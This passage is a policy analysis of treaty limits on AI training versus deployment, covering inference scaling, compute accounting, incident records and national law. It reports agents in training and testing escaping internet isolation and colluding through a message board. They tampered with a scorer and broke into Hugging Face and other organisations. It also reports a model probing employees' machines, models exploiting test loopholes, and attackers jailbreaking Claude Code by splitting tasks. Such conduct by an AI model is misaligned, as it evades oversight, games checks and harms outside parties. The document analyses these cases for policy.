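The effect also varies by task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much computation to train as the smaller gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model gained about five times as much from extra inference. On tau2-bench, an easier test of how well a model uses tools, the smaller model gained more. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a compatible result in a mathematical model. Extra inference is a better use of computation than extra training if the task is easy enough and there is a reliable way to score the answers, but its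 advantage shrinks as tasks get harder. This is somewhat reassuring for supporters of a training limit, who worry mainly about very difficult tasks.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) also predicts diminishing returns. It derives a pattern found in earlier experiments, in which accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of computation. If the first tenfold increase in inference computation adds five percentage points, the second also adds five but takes ten times as much extra computation.

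Developers can plan a training run around heavy inference. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that the best model size and amount of training data depend on how much inference the model will use. A training run of 10^24 FLOP can train 100 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens, or 10 billion parameters on 17 trillion. The smaller model needs a tenth as much computation per token, so it can make ten times as many attempts with the same inference compute. Both runs would comply with the same fixed limit on training compute, and such a limit would give developers another reason to choose whichever model gains more from inference.

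Researchers disagree about how much of the recent progress came from inference. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* attributes most of it to inference. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that models also use more computation because they now complete larger tasks. It estimates that, on the longest tasks frontier models complete half the time, they cost roughly 3% of what a human would charge, a share that has not grown as the models have improved. Rising inference bills are therefore weak evidence against a training threshold. Better evidence would be a model trained below the threshold that matched a much larger one on the same task.

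### One model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The two runs used different harnesses, the software through which a tester runs a model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the lower score came from a Standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The higher score came from a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

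The two headline scores also used different reasoning-effort settings, "max" for the first and "high" for the second. The table compares the harnesses at the same settings and gives the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
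| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 36 percentage points higher with the adapter harness than with the Standard harness, and the cost fell by a third. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra with the adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort with the Standard harness. Where both harnesses solved the same game at the same setting, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. Ord's formula cannot account for the gain from the adapter, because it adds capability only when inference increases.

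OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026), the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol had to work out each game afresh at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI trains and sells its models with this kind of memory, so the new harness arguably removed a handicap and added no ability.

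The main lesson for a treaty is that an inspector who tests a model in a poor harness could badly underestimate it. Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 99.9% with the same training. But the experiments do not show that a good harness lets a small model match a large one. The choice of model also made a large difference, with Sol scoring 7.8% and Astra 62.7% in the Standard harness. ARC Prize does not report either model's training compute, so this gap could come from more computation, better methods or both. To test a treaty threshold directly, researchers would have to run models trained with 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in the same good harness and see whether the differences shrank.

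### Open mathematical problems on a budget

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models the same budget to settle 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still unsolved as of August 2026. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of Astra settled two, and the other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, settled none.

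Adamczewski and Bloom then made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra settled five conjectures. The total cost was more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Another 172 attempts, on 56 of the remaining conjectures, settled none of them.

Because of an error in the benchmark run, the software charged Astra's tokens at about half their real price, so attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to between $545 and $572. In one of them, Astra disproved a third conjecture at a cost of $405, though Adamczewski and Bloom did not count this result in the official score. With less than twice the intended budget, Astra had settled three conjectures instead of two. Repeated attempts also helped, since Astra settled each of the other two in only one of three attempts.

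More inference should help on these problems, because Lean can reject a wrong proof with very little computation. Even so, spending several times as much raised Astra's total only from two solutions to five, and older models given the same $300 did not match it. If those results carried over to other fields, a treaty threshold would still protect against some dangers. But a low success rate is less reassuring when one success is enough, as it would be for someone designing a weapon.

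*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark page run by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch AI lists such outside solutions for context, and because later models may meet them in their training data. Nobody can tell how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from more inference without knowing the cost of each attempt and the number of failures. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) had made the same complaint about AI companies' earlier mathematical results.

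### When inference is part of training

Supporters of a training-only treaty can reply that developers do much of this inference before release. In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts at tasks are inference, but what it learns from them goes into its weights. Similarly, when a developer uses one model to write training data for another, the second model's weights are changed by the first model's inference. The new capability arises in the developer's data centre, where inspectors can count the computation before anyone has copied the weights.

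Google DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go. Its model proposed moves, and a search program ran the model thousands of times to look further ahead. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the moves that the search had chosen, and repeated the process. After 40 days, the model with search had an estimated rating of 5,185, while the best human players are in the low 3,000s. Without search, the model was rated 3,055, roughly the level of a professional, so searching during play still added more than 2,000 points to what the model had learned in training.

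Developers could try the same cycle with language models, and Ord thinks it might improve them very quickly. In October 2025 he noted that no laboratory was yet known to have made it work. Ruiloba Portilla thinks the cycle challenges thresholds more seriously than inference during deployment does, because the cost of producing good training data is falling fast. The study found no direct evidence that laboratories were running one.

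The supporters' reply is weaker if reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to use more inference later. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argues that most of the gains come from longer chains of reasoning, and that answers of a fixed length improve much less. If so, a developer trains the model in one place, but each user must still pay for inference to get the full benefit. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) counters that the data on reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of a given level of capability falls quickly. A capability that is expensive to use at first may therefore become cheap within a few years.

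A treaty has good reason to count post-training computation. Ord cites reports that xAI used approximately 10^26 FLOP on reinforcement learning for Grok 4, about as much as it used on pre-training. A treaty that counted only pre-training would have missed about half of the total.

### Counting post-training compute

The calculation is fairly simple if the developer keeps honest records. Generating a token takes two FLOP per parameter and learning from it takes six, so the example model, with 100 billion parameters, needs 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Under the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, the model could generate and learn from about 125 billion tokens, or 12.5 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each.

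Developers often discard most of the attempts. If the model makes ten attempts for every one it learns from, generation takes 20 × 10^11 FLOP per token kept, and learning takes 6 × 10^11. A rule that counted only learning would cover less than a quarter of the computation. A treaty should therefore define training as all the computation a developer uses to produce or change a model's parameters, including the computation used to generate discarded attempts.

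The treaty would also have to add up this computation over the model's whole history. Otherwise, a developer could split one prohibited run into several permitted ones, or a second developer could continue where the first stopped. Anyone who fine-tuned a published model would inherit its total and any duties that came with it.

Data written by another model are harder to count. Suppose a company trains a small model on answers from a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If the treaty counts only the computation that produced those answers, the small model can acquire some of the larger one's ability while adding very little to the company's counted total. If it counts the larger model's entire training, a start-up that used a chatbot to write a few thousand examples would exceed the limit. Negotiators could exempt small quantities of data, but they would have little evidence for choosing the quantity.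 A company may also decide to train on its customers' conversations months after its model produced them, and the original inference would become part of a training run only at that point.

### Why deployment inference is harder to count

A treaty could also count inference during deployment by putting its limit on Ord's effective total. Ord thinks this would cause serious problems. Training thresholds regulate models as dangerous objects, but a threshold that included inference would also depend on how people used them. Under a limit of 10^26 effective FLOP, for example, Ord's formula would allow a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to run at 700 times the normal inference but not at 800 times. To check compliance, inspectors would need to know how every owner of a copy was running it, and inference on private machines is particularly hard to monitor.

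Ord suggests two thresholds instead. The rules would cover any model pre-trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and any model above a lower figure, such as 10^24 FLOP, that its developer had post-trained to benefit from heavy inference. The rule would still apply to models themselves, but it would be less clear because officials would have to decide which kinds of post-training counted. If nearly all new models reasoned at length, the lower figure would in practice become the only threshold.

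He also suggests that regulators could rely more on tests of what a model can do with a large inference budget. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to account for inference when they assess risk. A treaty could require such tests at intervals during training, though the results would depend on the harness, as Astra's scores did.

A simpler remedy is to set the training limit lower. If states wanted no model to exceed an effective 10^26 FLOP even with 10,000 times the normal inference, Ord's formula would put the limit at about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. About 46 H100 chips could do that much training in 100 days at 40% utilisation, and inspectors would find them even harder to detect than the 290 needed to reach the MIRI draft's limit.

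### Models that learn while in use

Astra learned the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games as it played, writing down objects, coordinates and plans in its own shorthand. In another harness, it also wrote a small set of software tools for each game. This learning is stored as text and code outside the weights. It is lost if the operator deletes the files, and it does not add to a count of training compute.

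A company could also design a product that updated its weights from daily use. If a model with 100 billion parameters learned from a million 1,000-token conversations a day, the updates would take 6 × 10^20 FLOP a day. The company would stay far below the MIRI draft's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP if a treaty treated each day as a separate training run. If the treaty added the days together, the company would pass the draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about five and a half months. It would then have to stop the updates while customers went on using the model.

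## At which stage harm occurs

An AI model can cause harm during training, during testing, when the developer's own staff use it, or once outsiders have access. Critics of a training-only treaty argue that nearly all the harm so far has come from outside use, which such a treaty would leave to national law. Public records of AI incidents support this claim if harm is measured by the number of cases, but the records are incomplete and rarely measure how serious each case was.

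### Recorded harm

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports, mostly from the news, of harm involving AI. It has 346 incidents for 2025, according to Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety*. Researchers at the news site Cybernews sorted them by type.

| Type of incident | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Deepfakes (synthetic voice, video or images of a person) | 179 |
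| Fraud | 132 |
| Fraud that used deepfakes, included in both rows above | 107 |
| Violent or unsafe content | 37 |

Deepfakes, fraud or both account for 204 incidents (179 + 132 − 107), or 59% of the total. In nearly all of them, someone outside the developer's company must have used a finished tool to deceive or imitate people. A woman in Florida lost $15,000 to scammers who imitated her daughter's voice, and a British widow lost about £500,000 to fraudsters posing as the actor Jason Momoa. The cases of unsafe content include the suicide of a 16-year-old whose distress ChatGPT allegedly reinforced. OpenAI denies that its chatbot contributed to his death.

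A limit on large training runs would have done little to prevent this fraud. Programs that clone a voice or alter a video usually take far less computation to train than a frontier language model, and many already run on private machines. Some recorded harm involves even simpler systems. A recent entry in the AI Incident Database concerns a former California police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her other partners. Ending frontier training altogether would not prevent this kind of misuse.

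*International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate images made without consent among the harms already happening. According to the report, these harms are well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capability and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition included. A government that relied on it alone to decide what a treaty should cover would therefore overlook discrimination, one of the harms that critics of a training-only treaty most want to address.

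Cyberattacks fit the critics' argument less well, because they seem to depend more on how capable the newest models are. The website *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 289 published reports of attacks since 2023 in which the use of AI is stated or credibly suspected. AI assisted a human attacker in most of these and carried out part or all of the attack itself in the rest.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did part or all of the work itself |
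|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

The share in the last column rose from 16% in 2025 to 45% in 2026. Some of the increase may reflect closer attention from security firms, but better models are a likely cause too. If so, a training limit that began in 2024 might have prevented some of these attacks, even though they all happened after deployment.

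### Gaps in the records

Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Time that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects more media scrutiny of AI. The database misses harm that journalists don't cover and coverage that nobody submits. The EU AI Act and California's law on frontier AI require developers to report incidents to the authorities, but only the most serious ones.

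The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, distinguishes AI incidents, which have caused harm, from AI hazards, which could cause it. Its public monitor relies on news reports. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reported incidents and hazards into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. A theme's share can fall because reporters have turned to other topics, even if the harm has not declined.

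*AI Hacking Incidents* grades the evidence for each of the 289 attacks and classes 146 as confirmed. It found only one independent publisher for 201 of the 289. Many reports of attacks come from AI companies and security firms that sell protection against attacks or compete on safety, so they have commercial reasons to publicise some cases and keep quiet about others.

These gaps affect some harms more than others. A fraud victim knows the money is gone, but a job applicant whom a model ranked last may never learn that a model was involved. The records therefore probably undercount discrimination.

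Incidents inside AI companies are also easy to miss. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan notes in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) that the events closely resembled those that led to the Hugging Face breach in July.

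The critics' claim that most harm occurs in deployment is therefore well supported for recorded incidents and probably true of all harm that has occurred. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so harm has far more opportunities to occur when people outside the developer use a system than when the developer tests it. But nobody has a reliable count of harm at each stage, and the counts for training and testing depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose.

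### Incidents in outside use and internal deployment

In September 2025, Anthropic noticed that attackers were using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers chose about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. They got past the model's safety training by splitting the attack into innocent-looking tasks and claiming to work for a security firm testing defences.

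Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The AI made mistakes, such as inventing login details. Anthropic detected the activity and spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts and warning the organisations affected. Inspectors watching the model's training could not have seen any of this, because the attackers deceived the model only after its release. But Anthropic says the attack relied on abilities that models barely had a year earlier, so a strict limit on training might have delayed it.

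Internal deployment has produced incidents as well. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI let some of its staff use a model trained for long-running tasks and found new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It paused access and built new tests and monitoring. When it replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, they caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other running machines in its user's account and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees.

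### The Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during testing, but the behaviour behind it began in training. In May, OpenAI started reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not intend to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and, in many tasks, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent left a note for others in a shared software store on 12 May, and another reached the internet through the same store on 26 May.

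A team at OpenAI saw some of this activity in late May, but the managers who handled a failure of the store in early July did not know about the messages or understand their significance. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July, agents had created a new message board. Over the following days, they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alerts led it to investigate.

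In the tests, agents had to find and exploit weaknesses in software. There were 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not solve a task looked for ways to cheat.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated the attack independently and without payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The most common reason in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. The investigation covered only 7 to 13 July and did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or check its account of the causes.

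In that account, training was partly to blame. OpenAI found that agents probed restrictions and sent unauthorised messages more often as one of the model's training runs went on. The training rewarded some of the cheating, which may have made the model more likely to cheat in later tests. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators in such cases to determine, among other things, whether the misbehaviour can be traced to specific reinforcement-learning runs. If it can, the cause of an incident may lie at an earlier stage than the harm, and counting incidents by the stage at which harm occurs will understate the importance of training.

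### Other incidents in testing and training

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six had led to break-ins at three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the test environment had left a connection open. The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

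In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data, and continued after writing in its reasoning that the system was real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion. Without the review, these incidents might never have entered any incident database. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) now lists them, with an AI-generated summary.

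The UK government's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, which took two unsanctioned actions involving outside online services while trying to complete a simulated attack. The agents had internet access but no explicit instructions on how they could use it, which the institute identified as a possible cause, according to OpenAI.

On 20 September 2026, during training, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring produced an alert, but the run did not stop automatically, although OpenAI had expected it to. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company then paused other training, testing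 and tool-based use of its most capable models. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) describes the incident as less severe than earlier ones. By the OECD's definitions, it may have been a hazard rather than an incident.

The table lists these cases by stage. The last column shows whether each case would have fallen under a treaty that set safety conditions for training, such as isolation from the internet, monitoring and a duty to stop a run after a serious alert.

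| Case | Stage | Effect outside the developer | Covered by safety conditions for training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September 2026 search task | Training | An agent sent questions to a public chatbot | Yes |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Testing, after related behaviour in training | Break-in, with loss of credentials and some private data | The training was; the tests only if the treaty included them |
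| Anthropic's three breaches, from April 2026 | Testing | Break-ins at three organisations | Only if the treaty included tests |
| UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Testing | Unsanctioned use of online services | Only if the treaty included tests by outsiders |
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Internal deployment | The examples above concern OpenAI's own systems | No |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Outside use | About thirty targets and a small number of successful break-ins | No |
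| Deepfake fraud, 2025 | Outside use | 107 recorded cases | No |

### Counting FLOP or setting conditions

A treaty that only required developers to count and report FLOP would not have prevented any of these cases. OpenAI could have reported the size of its training runs correctly, and its agents would still have broken into Hugging Face.

A low ceiling on training FLOP would have had much more effect. The companies do not publish the training compute of most of the models in the table, but GPT-4 already exceeded 10^25 FLOP, so the newer ones are very likely above the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24. If states had enforced that limit early enough, most of these models would not exist. That would have prevented the breaches, but it would also have prevented all the useful work those models do, and it would not have stopped most deepfake fraud.

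Safety conditions would allow the training to continue. They might resemble the measures OpenAI adopted in response to the breach. The company now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

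A treaty could make such measures compulsory and require companies to report early warnings to an inspector. The messages that OpenAI's staff saw in late May might then have reached an inspector six weeks before the breach, though the inspector might not have understood them any better than OpenAI did. The September incident also shows that such measures can fail, since OpenAI already had monitoring and expected the run to stop automatically.

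The cases in testing also happened partly because both companies had switched off or left out safeguards that protect their released products, to measure what the models could do. OpenAI later found that its model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its tests. Each company is assessing its own product, but if they are right, these models were less likely to attack strangers' computers by accident after release than before.

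To cover such tests, a training-only treaty would have to treat testing as part of training and require better isolation when a developer removes a model's usual safeguards. That would be a modest extension, because testing and training involve the same developer, the same buildings and often the same computers. The treaty would also have to apply to outside testers, since the connection that Anthropic's models used was in a partner's test environment.

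### Realised and expected harm

Supporters of a training-only treaty can accept that most harm so far has come from deployment. They are mainly concerned with a tail risk, a rare event with very large losses, which would not appear in any incident database until it had happened.

If AI caused a thousand incidents a year at $1 million each, the annual loss would be $1 billion. If there were also a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, the expected annual loss from the catastrophe would be $10 billion, ten times the loss from ordinary incidents. At a probability of 0.01%, the two losses would be equal, and below that the ordinary incidents would cost more.

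We cannot tell from incident databases whether the yearly probability of catastrophe is above or below 0.01%. Five years without a catastrophe would be almost equally likely if that probability were 0.1% (a 99.5% chance) or 0.01% (a 99.95% chance). Over 30 years, however, a yearly probability of 0.1% would amount to about a 3% chance of catastrophe.

The databases do affect the other side of the comparison. If they missed nine incidents out of ten, the true total in the example would be 10,000 incidents costing $10 billion. The probability at which the two losses were equal would then rise from 0.01% to 0.1%.

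A government also has to ask how much of each loss a policy would prevent. The yearly saving is

share of catastrophic loss prevented × probability × $10 trillion + share of ordinary loss prevented × $1 billion

Suppose control of training would prevent 50% of the catastrophic loss and 5% of the ordinary loss, while rules on use would prevent 10% of the catastrophic loss and 40% of the ordinary loss. The table gives the yearly saving from each policy at different probabilities.

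| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected catastrophic loss | Saved by control of training | Saved by rules on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 billion | $50.05 billion | $10.4 billion |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | $5.05 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 0.01% | $1 billion | $0.55 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 0.001% | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.41 billion |

With these shares, controlling training saves more if the probability is above about 0.009%. But the 50% figure is generous. Controlling training would prevent less if developers could hide their runs, if dangerous weights were already public, or if heavy inference made smaller models dangerous. The next table changes only the 50% share.

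| Share of catastrophic loss that control of training prevents | Yearly chance above which it saves more than rules on use |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.009% |
| 20% | 0.035% |
| 12% | 0.175% |
| 10% or less | None; rules on use always save more |

Someone who thinks catastrophe is quite likely could therefore still prefer rules on use if they thought limits on training would not work. Conversely, someone who puts the probability at only 0.02% should favour controlling training if it would prevent half of the loss.

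Governments can also control both training and use. If the two policies worked independently, together they would prevent 55% of the catastrophic loss and 43% of the ordinary loss. At a probability of 0.1%, a treaty covering both stages would save $5.93 billion a year before compliance costs, about 17% more than the $5.05 billion saved by a training-only treaty. The narrower treaty would be the better choice if adding rules on use made governments much less likely to sign. Combined with national laws on use, it would save just as much as the broader treaty if those laws worked as well as international ones.

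People who fear human extinction would object that $10 trillion is far too low, since it is less than a tenth of what the world economy produces in a year. With a high enough figure, even a tiny probability outweighs all ordinary harm. Sceptics can reply that this reasoning would justify almost any restriction, because anyone can imagine a larger disaster. Ordinary harm is certain and affects identifiable people, who may reasonably object to waiting while governments deal with a danger that might not exist.

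The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may commit themselves to measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The Hugging Face breach provides some of the missing evidence. It makes one part of a loss-of-control scenario more credible, because the agents evaded restrictions and cooperated without instructions. OpenAI itself calls the breach a "warning shot". But the damage was tiny compared with $10 trillion, and one event under reduced safeguards is not enough to calculate a yearly probability.

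### Preventing each kind of harm

Controlling training is most useful against harm that requires a more capable model than anyone has yet built. It can do little about harm that existing or small models can cause, which includes most fraud and discrimination. A treaty's safety conditions could require developers to test large models for bias, but an employer could still use a fair model unfairly, or use a simple scoring program that no compute threshold would cover.

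Harm from biological misuse is harder to assign to either training or deployment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This is evidence of possible harm, but it does not show that an attack has occurred. A treaty could stop developers from training more capable models, or require them to remove dangerous material from the training data. Neither measure would affect models whose weights were already public.

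For biological misuse and loss of control, a treaty that allowed training to continue would also depend on good tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers may miss a dangerous capability before deployment.

| Harm | What control of training can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
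| Fraud | More persuasive future models, if building them takes a run above the limit | Fraud with existing or small models for text, voice and images |
| Discrimination | Some biases in large models, if the treaty requires tests for them | Unfair use by employers or public bodies; bias in small scoring programs |
| Cyberattack | New models that can attack with less human help; break-ins by agents during training, and during tests if the treaty includes them | Attacks with models that are already available, including with better scaffolds |
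| Biological misuse | New models that give more expert help; training on dangerous material | Misuse of published or stolen weights, or of small specialised models |
| Loss of control | New models too capable for their developers to control; some escapes during training | Failures of existing models in internal or outside use; models from secret training runs |

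## Can national law contain deployment harms that cross borders?

A treaty confined to training would leave fraud, discrimination and most misuse of finished models to national law. National law works best when the victim, the culprit and the company that runs the model are all in one country. But a fraudster in one country may use a model from a second, hosted in a third, to defraud a pensioner in a fourth. The pensioner's government must then apply its law to people and companies outside its territory.

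### Tools against a foreign model

A government's most direct tool is control over access to its own market. The EU AI Act requires developers from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU. The EU can fine a company that breaks the rules or cut off its access to the EU market, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). A company that earns money in Europe therefore has good reason to comply.

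A state can also write laws that apply to conduct abroad. The EU AI Act covers some foreign systems simply because people in the Union use their output, and American export controls can restrict who uses an American product in other countries. But a government can usually collect a fine only if the company has staff, property or customers within its reach.

Liability law lets victims seek compensation themselves. An EU directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026 treats software as a product. If the manufacturer is outside the Union, a person injured by the software can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's representative. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not money lost to a scam or a job lost to a biased model. Victims of those harms depend on other laws.

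Police and regulators can also ask their foreign counterparts for help. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires each member to keep a contact point open around the clock, so that police in other countries can ask for evidence to be preserved before someone deletes it. China and Russia are not members.

| Tool | If the operator is unknown | If the weights are public | If the host state refuses to act |
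|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | There is no company to fine or exclude | Regulators can remove an app, but people can still run the model | It works only on a company that wants the market |
| Rules with effect abroad | There is no defendant | Too many people run copies for regulators to find them all | A fine goes unpaid unless the company has assets in the country |
| Liability | There is nobody to sue | The developer can blame whoever changed or misused the copy | Foreign courts may not enforce the judgment |
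| Cooperation | Police can trace the operator only if someone kept records | No provider has records of use on private machines | The request goes unanswered |

Italy faced two of these problems in January 2025. Its data protection authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights and run it themselves.

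A treaty on deployment would not have solved the problem of the weights, since DeepSeek had already published them, and it would not help police identify a fraudster. It would help most when the operator is a known company and its home state could act but has no duty to. This gap is narrower than critics of a training-only treaty often suggest, but the two best-known disputes of 2026, over Medicare and Fable 5, both fall within it.

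### Rules in force in December 2026

The table compares the main rules on deployment in four jurisdictions as of early December 2026, with the American states in a separate row.

| Jurisdiction | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers of the most advanced models must reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Chatbots must identify themselves, and deepfakes need labels. Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, start in December 2027 | The AI Office can demand information, test models, order changes, restrict market access and impose fines |
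| United States, federal | There appears to be no general law on AI deployment. Laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection apply, and reviews before release are voluntary | Agencies and courts can punish violations; export controls can stop foreign use at once |
| American states | California requires large developers to publish safety plans and frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. A similar law in New York starts on 1 January 2027 | California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
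| China | Public chatbots need a security assessment and registration, and must obey content rules. Labels are compulsory, and human-like services have extra duties | Officials can suspend a service, remove an app or block a foreign site |
| United Kingdom | There appears to be no general AI law. Laws on data protection, equality and online safety apply | Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine online services up to 10% of worldwide revenue. The AI Security Institute cannot compel a developer to submit a model for testing |

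The EU has the widest powers over foreign developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

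So far, the Commission's AI Office has mostly requested information, sending its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, one about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and the other sent to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

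On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' break-ins, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had been reporting incidents but Brussels lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

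The Act's coverage of such incidents is also disputed. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. If they are right, the Act would give the EU no authority over an unreleased American model that attacked a European company.

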